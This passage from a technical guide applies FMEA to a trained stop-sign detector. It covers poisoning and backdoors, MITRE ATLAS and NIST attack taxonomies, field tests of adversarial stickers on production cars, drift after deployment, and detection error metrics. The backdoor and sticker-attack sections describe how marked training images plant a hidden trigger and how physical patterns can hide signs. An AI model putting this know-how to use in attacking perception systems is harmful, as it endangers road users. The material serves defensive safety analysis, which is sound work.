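Some poisoning makes a model worse on all inputs, and ordinary tests usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning, which changes the answer for a few chosen inputs, is harder to notice. So is a backdoor, which changes the answer only for inputs that carry a certain mark. Suppose 100 of Hawkins's 52,000 images show stop signs with such a mark, and someone has given them all the same wrong label. They make up only about 0.2% of the data, but the model can still learn the wrong label because every marked stop sign has it, just as it learns systematic labelling errors. If no test image has the mark, the test score hardly changes.

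A backdoor works like a shortcut that someone has planted. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. Many detection tools, for instance, assume that the mark that triggers the backdoor always looks the same, so they can miss a mark that varies.

The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe involved models that kept learning from what people sent them: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. The stop-sign detector has fixed weights, so nobody can poison it from the roadside. It is more vulnerable during development, through the weights taken from the truck's network or the model that generates synthetic rain. Recording where each came from is a useful control.

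### How the security catalogues divide the field

MITRE ATLAS (2026), a knowledge base from the American research organisation MITRE, breaks an attack into steps. Each of its 16 tactics is an attacker's aim at one step, and the techniques listed under it are ways to achieve that aim. The NIST report instead classifies whole attacks, with separate schemes for generative models and for predictive models such as the detector. The table uses the predictive scheme.

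| Basis of division | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE ATLAS, release 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Disrupt the service, cause wrong outputs or extract private information | Tactics such as "Exfiltration" (theft of data) and "Impact" |
| Knowledge | Full ("white-box"), partial ("gray-box") or minimal ("black-box") | Covered by the tactic "AI Model Access" |
| Access | Control of training data, labels, model, source code or inputs in use, or permission to send queries | Tactics "AI Model Access" and "Initial Access" |
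| Stage | Training or deployment | Steps of the attack, from "Reconnaissance" to "Impact" |

MITRE also gives techniques a maturity level, which reflects the evidence that attackers can use them. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as "shown to work in a research or academic setting". The other levels are "demonstrated" and "realized". An analyst should not convert these levels into occurrence ratings. For example, acquiring public datasets and models is a "realized" technique, but downloading a dataset does not by itself cause a failure such as a car missing a sign.

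The MITRE ATLAS knowledge base changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, as part of work that expanded coverage of AI agents and language models. For the stop-sign detector, an analyst can start with the techniques that MITRE labels "Predictive AI".

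### Physical harm or loss of secrecy

Only some attacks can make the vehicle behave dangerously. The table sorts the NIST classes by their possible effect on the detector:

| Attack class | Possible effect | Place in the worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (altered input) | Sign missed, or reported where none exists | Cause |
| Targeted or backdoor poisoning | Chosen signs or marked signs missed | Cause |
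| Availability poisoning | More errors on all images | Cause |
| Model poisoning | Altered weights produce general or selective errors | Cause |
| Energy-latency attack | Detections arrive too late | Cause |
| Model extraction | None directly | None |
| Data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference | None; they reveal facts about the training data | None |

Model extraction still matters to security engineers because an attacker with a copy of the model can use it to prepare a better evasion attack.

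Many ATLAS techniques are also preparatory steps. MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, reproduces three entries that bear more directly on physical harm. *Physical Environment Access* covers changes to the place where a model collects its data, such as the roadside. *Physical Countermeasures* covers objects that interfere with a model or its sensors, such as printed stickers and laser pointers. *External Harms* includes harm to users and the public, so it belongs in the worksheet's effects column. D3FEND does not yet link any of the three to the artifacts it uses to match attacks with defences, so the analyst has to find controls elsewhere.

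### Whether attacks belong in an FMEA

Catalogues differ on whether to list attacks and accidental failures together. Siva Kumar and colleagues include both, while Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker. A team filling in an FMEA worksheet has to make the same choice.

The main argument against including attacks is that an occurrence rating assumes nobody chooses when or where the cause occurs. Suppose vandals deface one stop sign in 1,000, and a missed sign would lead to a crash at one junction in 100. If the two are unrelated, one junction in 100,000 has both a defaced sign and the conditions for a crash. But an attacker can deliberately choose a dangerous junction, and then the two rates can't simply be multiplied. Past frequency is also a poor guide, because an attack can become common soon after someone publishes a method. An attacker can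 also deface a sign and dazzle a second sensor at the same time, a combination that FMEA can miss.

Security engineers have their own method for these problems, threat analysis. The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, calls for such an analysis, which can rate an attack by the time, expertise and equipment it requires.

The argument for including attacks is that they can cause the same wrong outputs as accidents. A car that misses a stop sign drives into the junction whatever caused the miss. If the worksheet leaves out attacks, its list of causes is incomplete, and the team may make a bad decision, such as dropping the map of known stop signs because accidental causes alone do not justify its cost.

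A sensible compromise is to list the attack as a cause in the FMEA and rate its likelihood in a linked threat analysis. The FMEA records the effects and the severity rating, while the threat analysis covers the attack's feasibility and the security controls. The team enters a reference to the threat analysis in place of an occurrence rating.

A row without a risk priority number can be overlooked when the team ranks its rows. The team therefore needs a separate rule for such rows, for example that each stays open until security engineers have either added a control or accepted the risk in writing.

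### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) is an early report of altered speed-limit signs consistently fooling a commercial system in real driving conditions. A later test on several cars found that such attacks rarely carry over from one system to another.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars with stickers, using patterns from three published methods. Because car makers keep their sign-recognition models secret, the researchers designed the patterns on two kinds of public model and hoped they would also work on the cars. Some cars recognised only one of the two signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

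The cars recognised every unaltered sign, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested academic models. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, so the overall rate is little use for a worksheet, and a team has to test its own detector. The published rates were also a poor guide to which method would work. A method with a published rate of 18.9% fooled that car, while one with a rate of 89.8% fooled none.

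Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory explains much of the gap. Three of the four cars still remembered a sign a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, stickers have to work every time the car could register the sign. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the car needs one second to register a sign, the sign is in view for m seconds, and the attack works in each second with probability f. The chances of success are then

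hiding a real sign: f^m

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − f)^m

With f = 50% and m = 5, they are 3% and 97%. So sign memory is a control for missed signs, but it makes false reports worse. A team that adds it has to review both rows.

The formula assumes that success in one second does not affect the chance of success in the next. But the same stickers in the same light may well work throughout the approach or not at all, in which case hiding the sign would succeed in half of all approaches. Sign memory also fails to explain the results for stop signs, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled has it.

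The tests took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so the cars had far more chances to recognise the sign than they would on a road. The researchers ran each combination only three times, so even with no successes, the true success rate could be as high as 63%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Because they judged success by the sign display inside the car, the results do not show how a car that brakes for signs would behave.

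Other recent experiments resemble road conditions less closely. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested signs printed on A4 paper and found that attacks succeeded less often as distance increased. These distances are hard to compare with those on a road because the prints are small. A 20 cm print half a metre away fills as much of the picture as an 80 cm sign at two metres.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested networks on a real speed-limit sign with paper strips covering about 19% of its surface. Four ordinary networks named the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions with a proposed defence did so in 12 of 16. The sign was at most 4.58 metres away, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second, so the result is weak evidence about a detector that has to find signs from 80 metres away. The researchers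 also did not design the strips to beat the new defence. Such tests matter because Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed around them.

### The row for a defaced stop sign

The detector's output does not depend on why someone painted on the sign. Ordinary graffiti and deliberate defacement therefore share a failure mode and its effects, but they differ in where they appear and how likely they are to cause a miss. Random paint seldom forms the pattern that most disrupts detection, whereas an attacker can look for a pattern that hides the sign from the detector but leaves it readable to drivers. Good results on ordinary graffiti are thus weak evidence of how well the detector handles deliberate patterns.

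Real attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-website detector in which attackers relied on techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can paint over it. A map of known stop signs helps against both this and more elaborate attacks.

The worksheet below has a separate entry for each trigger. The ratings are illustrative, and the detection rating for graffiti assumes that Hawkins's tests on damaged signs include signs with graffiti.

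| Column | Accidental graffiti | Deliberate defacement |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Trained stop-sign detector | Trained stop-sign detector |
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed | Stop sign missed |
| Cause: insufficiency | Too few training images of painted signs | Model's output changes when stickers cover a small part of the sign |
| Cause: trigger | Paint or stickers placed without regard to the detector | Paint or stickers chosen to hide the sign from the detector |
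| Local effect | No stop sign in the object database | No stop sign in the object database |
| End effect | Vehicle does not halt in time | Vehicle does not halt in time |
| Controls | More images of painted signs; map of known stop signs | Tests with adversarial patterns; map of known stop signs; controls from the threat analysis |
| Ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 4, detection 4; risk priority number 144 | Severity 9, detection 8; likelihood rated in the linked threat analysis; no risk priority number |

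## Degradation after deployment

A detector with fixed weights can still miss more signs each year, because the images, the equipment around it or the correct answers change. FMEA's idea of degradation comes from parts that wear out, and it only partly fits such a detector.

### Worse without wear

A car's traffic-sign detector can get worse because the roads change, even though its weights stay the same. Reinstalling the weights therefore doesn't help, whereas replacing a worn bearing fixes the problem. A bearing's chance of failing in the next hour rises with use, but a change on the roads can affect every car with the same release, however new the car is. The detector can also recover without any repair, for example when snow melts off the signs.

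| What changes | Stop-sign example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Road authority introduces a new stop sign | Detector misses a design it has never seen |
| The sensor | Lens hazes over, or a garage fits a different camera | Distant signs lose contrast |
| Upstream software | Camera update sharpens the images | The same scene reaches the network as different numbers |
| The users | Driver watches the road less after months of correct stops | Nobody corrects a miss |
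| Data that depend on the model's output | Cars build a map of stop signs from the detector's reports | Missed signs never enter the map |

The camera does wear physically, so conventional reliability data can help with the camera's worksheet. "Lens hazes over" is a failure mode in that worksheet and a cause in the detector's.

Hong and colleagues suggest measuring an AI system's life in use cycles, calls to the algorithm or, for cars, miles. Mileage is suitable for tracking gradual wear, such as dust and scratches on a lens. But a new road sign design is introduced on a particular date, regardless of a car's mileage, so a worksheet may need both mileage and calendar time.

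When users adapt to a system, the effect of a failure changes more than its frequency. *From model failure to system harm*, which covers AI in healthcare, reports that staff accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. Similarly, a driver who has learned to ignore the car's warnings is a weaker control than was assumed in the worksheet at release.

The last row of the table describes a feedback loop between the map and the detector. Several earlier worksheet rows rely on a map of known stop signs as a control. If the fleet builds that map from the detector's own reports, the map and the detector fail on the same signs.

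Retraining can create another loop. Suppose 10% of stop signs are half hidden, and the cars send back only images in which the detector found a sign. If it finds 60% of the hidden signs and 98% of the others, the hidden share of the returned images is

0.10 × 60% / (0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 98%) = 6.4%

When a detector's reports determine which images are collected, the next training set under-represents the signs that the detector handles worst. Collecting some images at random breaks this feedback loop.

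### Four patterns of drift

Researchers usually sort drift by how the data change over time:

| Pattern | Stop-sign example | Typical curve of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Camera update changes the colours overnight | Flat, then a step up |
| Gradual | Old and new sign designs coexist while the authority replaces them | Rises with the share of new signs, then levels off |
| Incremental | Lens hazes a little more each month | Almost flat at first, then steeper |
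| Recurring | Snow covers signs every winter | Rises and falls once a year |

*Learning under Concept Drift* separated gradual from incremental drift because earlier writers had used "gradual" for both. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), the old and new concepts stay fixed during gradual drift, and only the probability of seeing each one changes. In incremental drift, the concept passes through intermediate states.

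Suppose the detector misses the old stop sign in 2% of frames and a new design in 40%. With these rates weighted as in the dusk example, the overall miss rate exceeds the permitted 5% once the new design makes up about 7.9% of stop-sign frames, and it levels off at 40% when the last old sign has gone. For the hazing lens, by contrast, suppose the detector's confidence in a certain distant sign starts at 0.82 and falls by 0.01 a month. The sign stays in the object database for a year, then disappears when the confidence drops below the threshold of 0.7. If many signs start with similar confidence, they disappear within a few months of each other.

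A jump in errors is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the data. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) warns that the four patterns do not cover every case. Their names also vary. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "abrupt" and "immediate" as other names for sudden drift, and "stepwise" for incremental drift.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) keeps the same four types and measures the length of a drift by the number of samples until the new concept is established. An analyst has to convert that number into days or miles. A camera that takes ten frames a second collects a million samples in about 28 hours of driving, while a clinic may need years to collect as many.

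### The 2022 study of ageing models

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how models change with age. They used 32 datasets from four fields: weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares. They paired each dataset with four types of model (a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network), which gave 128 combinations.

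The experiment replayed past data as if someone had deployed the model at the time. The researchers trained a model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it dT days later, and repeated this 20,000 times with different dates and delays. Each time, they calculated the relative error:

E_rel = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Relative error is the mean squared error (MSE) divided by its value at the date of deployment (t₀), so a value of 2 means that the error has doubled. The study included only model-dataset pairs with good initial predictions and datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to predict. Models degraded in 91% of these pairs.

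People have since applied that figure more broadly than the experiment supports. Vela and colleagues give no cut-off for degradation, so the 91% may include slight increases in error as well as severe ones. All the models predicted numbers, such as a temperature or a delay, and none interpreted images. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that the 91% is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade. The figure is equally unsuitable as an occurrence rating for a sign detector.

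The shapes of the error curves are more useful. Some models stayed accurate for years, while others broke down after a good first year. In some cases the median error stayed low but the gap between good and bad predictions widened, which a check on the average would miss. In others, the error rose and fell over a 365-day cycle. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a stronger cycle and higher error peaks than one trained on a full year.

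Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data cannot fully explain ageing, partly because two models aged differently on the same dataset. This comparison shows that the choice of model matters, but not that a model can age in an unchanged world. A fixed model's expected error is its average loss over the data it receives, so it stays the same if the joint distribution of inputs and answers does. The researchers excluded abrupt changes in the predicted quantity, but slower changes, or changes in its relation to the inputs, could remain. A worksheet entry therefore needs to record both the change outside the model and the weakness that makes this model sensitive to it.

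### Deployed models in medicine

Hospitals now publish some of the best field evidence, because they keep records of both the model's outputs and what happened to the patients.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's mammography system at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24, during which the system did not affect care. The team had set its threshold with images from about 2016. In the first weeks, the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the team adjusted the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

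The system still ranked suspicious images above normal ones as well as before, so the main problem was the threshold. Newer equipment was one likely reason. In the older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer machine and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor from the same maker. The mix of patients had also changed. The trial lasted about eight weeks, too short to track a trend, but it shows that an eight-year-old threshold can already be wrong when deployment begins.

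Upstream changes can also stop a model from running. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, that run more than 10,000 times a week. One algorithm's weekly count dropped to zero because someone had changed the text description of a type of scan, and the routing software no longer recognised it. Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often crashed on images from new CT scanners. These images were larger and had thinner slices than the ones it was built for. Staff reported the crashes one by one, but each case looked different, and the team found the pattern only in its annual review.

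Silent changes are harder to find than crashes, which leave a record, and their effect varies between models. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, some breast cancer models generalised well to images from updated ultrasound software, while others generalised poorly.

The longest of these records concerns a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to flag the tenth of its patients most likely to enter hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the score for about 5.5 million veterans a year, with its original coefficients:

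| Scores from December | All veterans with the outcome | Flagged veterans with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% |

Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift up to 2018 and link the later decline to the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic can hardly explain the whole decline, because the largest drop came with the scores from December 2019, and most of the following 90 days had passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals.

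Most of the decline follows from the outcome becoming rarer. The score caught about 48% of the veterans who went on to have the outcome in both 2016 and 2020. Since it always flags a tenth of all patients, the share of flagged patients with the outcome should be

48% × 3.8% / 10% = 18.2% in 2016

48% × 3.0% / 10% = 14.4% in 2020

These figures nearly match the observed ones. The score ranked patients about as well as before, so a team that monitored only its ranking would have seen no problem. Yet the study estimates 18,288 more false alarms in 2020 than in 2016. The town with few stop signs in the earlier example affects the detector in the same way.

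Deployed models do not always degrade. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an eye-screening system on images sampled about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases, and its overall performance was similar to that in earlier studies. But the results pool all the years, and the sample contained only 146 severe cases, or about eight a quarter, so a temporary decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

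### Updates that break working cases

Retraining can repair a model whose performance has degraded, but it can also introduce errors on inputs that the old model got right. Yan and colleagues call these "negative flips". A new release can contain many of them even if its overall error rate is lower. Suppose the old detector misses 40 of 1,000 stop signs and the new one misses 30, including 15 that the old one found. The new detector misses fewer signs overall, but cars now miss signs at 15 junctions where they used to stop and where drivers have learned to rely on them to do so.

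*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compares two image classifiers of the same design, trained on the same images from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are negative flips (images the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), replacing one model with the other introduces new errors on 5.2% of the test images without improving overall accuracy.

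The team then added a term to the training loss that keeps the new model's outputs close to the old model's, especially where the old model was right. In one test, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. A safety team may well accept that trade-off, but it also has to check that the new model does not repeat the old one's mistakes.

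Published flip rates use different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. Yan and colleagues divide by all test images, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, divides by only the cases the old model got right. By the second method, the 5.2% rate becomes 6.6%. The study found no universal signal for predicting which answers an update will break, so a team has to compare the two versions case by case, as it does after converting a model.

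### What a usable entry contains

Catalogue entries on degradation tend to be short. "Distributional shift over time", from the revised Bosch list, covers both a lens that hazes over three years and a camera update that changes every image overnight. These problems need different checks at different intervals. The drift row from Pan and colleagues is more detailed, listing causes, warning signals and controls, but it gives no time scale.

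An analyst can make such an entry usable by adding the fields below. The example is a replacement camera, and the limits are illustrative.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Change, and who makes it | Garage fits a newer camera model |
| Time scale | Sudden for each car, gradual across the fleet |
| Trigger for a check | Camera reports a model number that the team has not tested |
| First sign of trouble | Fewer stop signs reported per 1,000 miles on the same routes |
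| Limits | Investigate at 10% fewer; switch the function off at 25% fewer |
| Response | Test old and new cameras side by side, then adjust the threshold or retrain |
| Versions covered | Detector, camera and image software |

At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues receive an alert whenever a new scanner model appears in the data. A trigger like this works before a change harms a patient or driver. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* bases the response on the size of the change. A new scanner model calls for comprehensive re-validation, while an upgrade within the same model may need only a limited comparison. Running the same slides through both systems shows whether the final diagnosis changes.

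The first sign of degradation has to appear early enough to be useful. Kelly and colleagues monitored the recall rate because it was available within two weeks, whereas their full check for missed cancers takes 39 months. Such a substitute can also change for reasons other than degradation. For example, the count of reported stop signs also falls if a car takes different roads, which is why the condition "on the same routes" is included.

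A sentinel case, such as a stored test image, always gives the same answer if the weights and software are unchanged, so it cannot reveal a new sign design or a dirty lens. It can reveal changes to the model itself. For example, *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (2026) retested public AI models on the same X-rays after a month because vendors update them without notice.

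People are often the best signal that a deployed model has degraded, and automation removes them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals lose their usual audits of disagreements once no radiologist reads the images, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection. Similarly, a driverless car has no driver to brake when the detector misses a sign.

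Kolla and colleagues recommend adjusting a model's outputs after small, frequent shifts and retraining it after large, lasting ones. *High Time for Pathology AI* advises finding the cause before retraining and keeping the ability to restore the previous version. Listing versions matters because, as Pan and colleagues put it, evidence "expires" when the model or the tools around it change.

### The row for a new sign design

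Suppose the road authority introduces the new design from the gradual-drift example two years after release, and 10% of stop-sign frames shift to it each year. The overall miss rate passes 5% about nine and a half months later. But the miss rate on frames of the new signs is 40% from the day they go up, so the team should act on the announcement rather than wait for the average to rise.

The ratings are illustrative and apply to the first year of the new design. Without retraining, the occurrence rating might rise to 8 by the fifth year, and the risk priority number to 432. The map in the controls has to come from the authority's records, not from the detector's reports.

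| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Trained stop-sign detector |
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed |
| Cause: insufficiency | No training images of the new design |
| Cause: trigger | Car approaches a stop sign of the new design |
| Time scale | Gradual, over about ten years from the first installation |
| First sign | Authority announces the design; later, drivers brake at signs that the detector did not report |
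| Local effect | No stop sign in the object database |
| End effect | Vehicle does not halt in time |
| Controls | Named person who follows changes to sign rules; images of the new design before installation; map from the authority's records; case-by-case comparison of old and new releases |
| Ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 3, detection 6; risk priority number 162; review every year |

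## Wrong outputs of classifiers and object detectors as failure modes

The causes described so far, from missing images to a new sign design, all lead to wrong outputs. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that this leaves little to enter in the failure-mode column. They accept that some faults are specific to machine learning, such as a flaw in the training set or the network's structure. But in their view, such a fault can only raise the component's error rate, so the only type of failure is "an incorrect output for some input". They conclude that the existing rules for failure analysis in ISO 26262 also apply to learned components, because most failures of ordinary software take the same form.

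They are right about the form, but a worksheet with the single row "incorrect output" would be useless. Missing a stop sign can send the car into a junction, while falsely detecting one can cause a rear-end collision, and the two errors need separate ratings. Salay later helped develop a finer-grained tool, which the survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes as a variant of FMEA for classification that identifies failure modes and risk levels in perception models.

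### Confusion between classes

A yes-or-no classifier can give a false positive, detecting something that is absent, or a false negative, missing something that is present. With more classes, each pairing of a true class with a wrong predicted class is a different error, so Hawkins's 43 sign classes allow 43 × 42 = 1,806 kinds of error.

A confusion matrix counts how often each one occurs. Suppose a team tests the naming stage on 100 images of each of three signs:

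| True sign | Named "stop" | Named "give way" | Named "speed limit 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Give way | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Speed limit 50 | 1 | 0 | 99 |

For the class "stop", the six errors in its row are false negatives and the six in its column are false positives. Overall accuracy is 288 out of 300, or 96%. The five stop signs classified as "give way" and the five give-way signs classified as "stop" lower accuracy equally. But a car that mistakes a stop sign for a give-way sign may drive through the junction without stopping, while the opposite error makes it stop where it only had to yield. Another model might classify 98 stop signs correctly but classify nine give-way signs as "stop". Its accuracy would also be 96%, but it would miss two stop signs instead of six.

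Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, include this difference in the score. They give each confusion a severity level of 0, 1 or 2, convert the levels to 0, 1 and 10 points, and add up

risk = Σ S_ij × P_ij

where P_ij is the share of test images that show sign i and receive the name j, and S_ij is the severity score. They then compared several ways of combining the same three networks on 6,315 images:

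| Source of the weights | Accuracy | Severe errors | Minor errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model's suggestion | 98.50% | 13 | 42 | 0.027 |
| Each network's own risk score | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 0.021 |

The more accurate system has the higher risk. The difference of two severe errors could easily be due to chance, so most of the evidence comes from the minor errors.

The result also depends on the severity levels, some of which are hard to defend. Gao and colleagues give level 2 to a stop sign read as a speed limit but level 0 to one read as a danger warning or "go right", although the car fails to stop in all three cases. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) is much stricter and treats most confusions between legal categories as critical because they lead directly to a broken rule. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous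 Driving* (2023) uses costs such as fines and vehicle damage, so a speed limit read as "stop" costs more than one read as "construction". A team should derive its own levels from the effects column.

A worksheet with one row for every possible confusion between two signs would have 1,806 rows, too many to be practical. Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, in *Deep Learning Classifiers for Automated Driving* (2021), rank the confusions by how similar the trained network's raw scores are for training images of the two classes, so the ranking needs no test data. Their network made 388 errors on 10,000 test images. Of these, 284 fell in the highest-ranked quarter of confusions and only one in the lowest. Changes in brightness, contrast, blur or noise raised the number of errors to as many as 788, but the top quarter still accounted for 72% to 76% of them.

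The companion paper *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* combines this vulnerability with severity and calls for stronger evidence where the combined risk is higher. A worksheet can apply the same rule by giving likely or severe confusions separate rows and grouping the rest in a general row. Severe confusions need their own rows even when the signs look different, because about a quarter of the errors fell outside the top group.

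Gao and colleagues also publish an FMEA worksheet that is meant to contain all conceivable failure modes of traffic sign recognition. Only three of its eight entries describe the output: a wrong class, no output and a delay. The others include hardware failure and cybersecurity breaches, which are causes, and "misclassification due to adversarial samples", which repeats the wrong-class entry and adds a cause. No entry covers reporting a sign where none exists.

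### Misplaced confidence

A classifier can also attach the wrong confidence to its answer. Its confidences are well calibrated if, for every value c,

P(answer is correct | confidence is c) = c

so 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Suppose a team collects 900 answers with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 96% are right, and 100 answers with confidences between 0.8 and 0.9, of which only 55% are right. The average confidence in the smaller group is 0.85. A common summary score, the expected calibration error, weights the gap in each group by the group's size:

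0.9 × |0.96 − 0.95| + 0.1 × |0.55 − 0.85| = 0.039

Although the average gap is only four percentage points, the driving software accepts 45 wrong answers in the smaller group of 100, because all 100 exceed its threshold of 0.7. Such groups may well consist of unusual images. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, note that learned models are often overconfident on inputs that are rare in the training data.

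A poorly calibrated confidence score is a failure mode only where other software uses the score's value. If the software only compares the score with a threshold, the failure mode is a missed sign or a false report, and poor calibration is the cause.

### Six types of detection error

A detector also has to put a box in the right place. Engineers measure how well a predicted box fits the true one by intersection over union (IoU):

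IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that the boxes cover

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a predicted box is the right size but sits four pixels too far to the left. For a nearby sign of 40 × 40 pixels, the predicted and true boxes share 1,440 pixels and together cover 1,760, so the IoU is 0.82. For a distant sign of 10 × 10 pixels, the same shift gives an IoU of 60/140, or 0.43.

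*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detectors, sorts errors into six types. By default, a box counts as well placed if its IoU with a true object is at least 0.5, and as background if its IoU with every true object is at most 0.1.

| Type | Condition | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Well-placed box around a "no entry" sign, named "stop" |
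| Localisation | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class | Box covers only the top third of a stop sign |
| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | Box covers the top third of a "no entry" sign, named "stop" |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of the right class that already has a higher-scoring box | Two boxes on one stop sign |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Red awning named "stop" |
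| Missed | True object left undetected, with no classification or localisation error to account for it | Stop sign without any box |

TIDE's "missed" category is narrower than the one in the detector's worksheet. If the detector labels a stop sign "no entry", TIDE records a classification error, but the car still lacks the information that it has to stop. A team that uses TIDE to estimate how often the detector misses stop signs therefore has to add the mislabelled signs to TIDE's count of missed ones.

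To measure what each type costs, Bolya and colleagues use average precision (AP). AP is the area under the curve of precision (the share of reports that are right) against recall as the confidence threshold falls. They correct all errors of one type, leave the others alone, and record the gain:

ΔAP = AP after the correction − original AP

For example, a detector is run on a test set with four stop signs. Its detections, in descending order of confidence, are a correct box on one sign, a box on a patch of background, a correct box on a second sign, and a badly placed box on a third. It misses the fourth sign.

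| Correction | AP | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | – |
| Delete the background report | 50.0% | 8.3 |
| Move the badly placed box | 62.5% | 20.8 |
| Remove the missed sign from the count of true signs | 55.6% | 13.9 |
| Make all three corrections | 100% | 58.3 |

The separate gains add up to only 43 points because each correction increases the gain from the others. An earlier toolkit for the COCO dataset kept each correction in place when making the next. By that method, correcting the background report adds 8.3 points if the team does it first and 16.7 if it does it last, although the detector's output is the same.

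The main predecessor is a 2012 study by Hoiem and colleagues, *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*. They sorted only the most confident false positives, so the result depended on how many they included. They analysed missed objects separately. If a box was both badly placed and wrongly labelled, they counted it as a classification error. Their tool is still useful for analysing performance by object size. *Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the tool's five size groups, which range from the smallest 10% of objects in each class to the largest 10%. A stop sign's size in the image depends mainly on its distance, so these groups would show whether the detector mostly misses distant signs.

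### What the six types can and cannot tell an analyst

The type assigned to an error depends on the thresholds. Bolya and colleagues raised the threshold for a well-placed box from 0.5 to 0.9 while using the same detections from one detector on COCO. The score lost to localisation errors rose from 6.2 to 55.1 points, and the score lost to classification errors fell from 3.3 to 0.2.

IoU also suits the detector's third requirement poorly, because that requirement is in metres. If the distant sign is 75 cm wide, a four-pixel shift counts as a localisation error although it is only 30 cm sideways. A box of 9 × 9 pixels inside a true box of 10 × 10 has a good IoU of 0.81, but software that estimates distance from the size of the box would place a sign 72 metres away at 80 metres, an error far above the permitted 1.2 metres.

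The six error types also miss faults that change the confidence values but not the order of the detections. Bolya and colleagues use "calibration" to mean that a false detection should not have a higher confidence than a correct one, and AP depends only on this order. If a software fault halved every confidence, AP and the AP lost to each of the six types would stay the same, but every detection would fall below the threshold of 0.7 and the car would find no signs.

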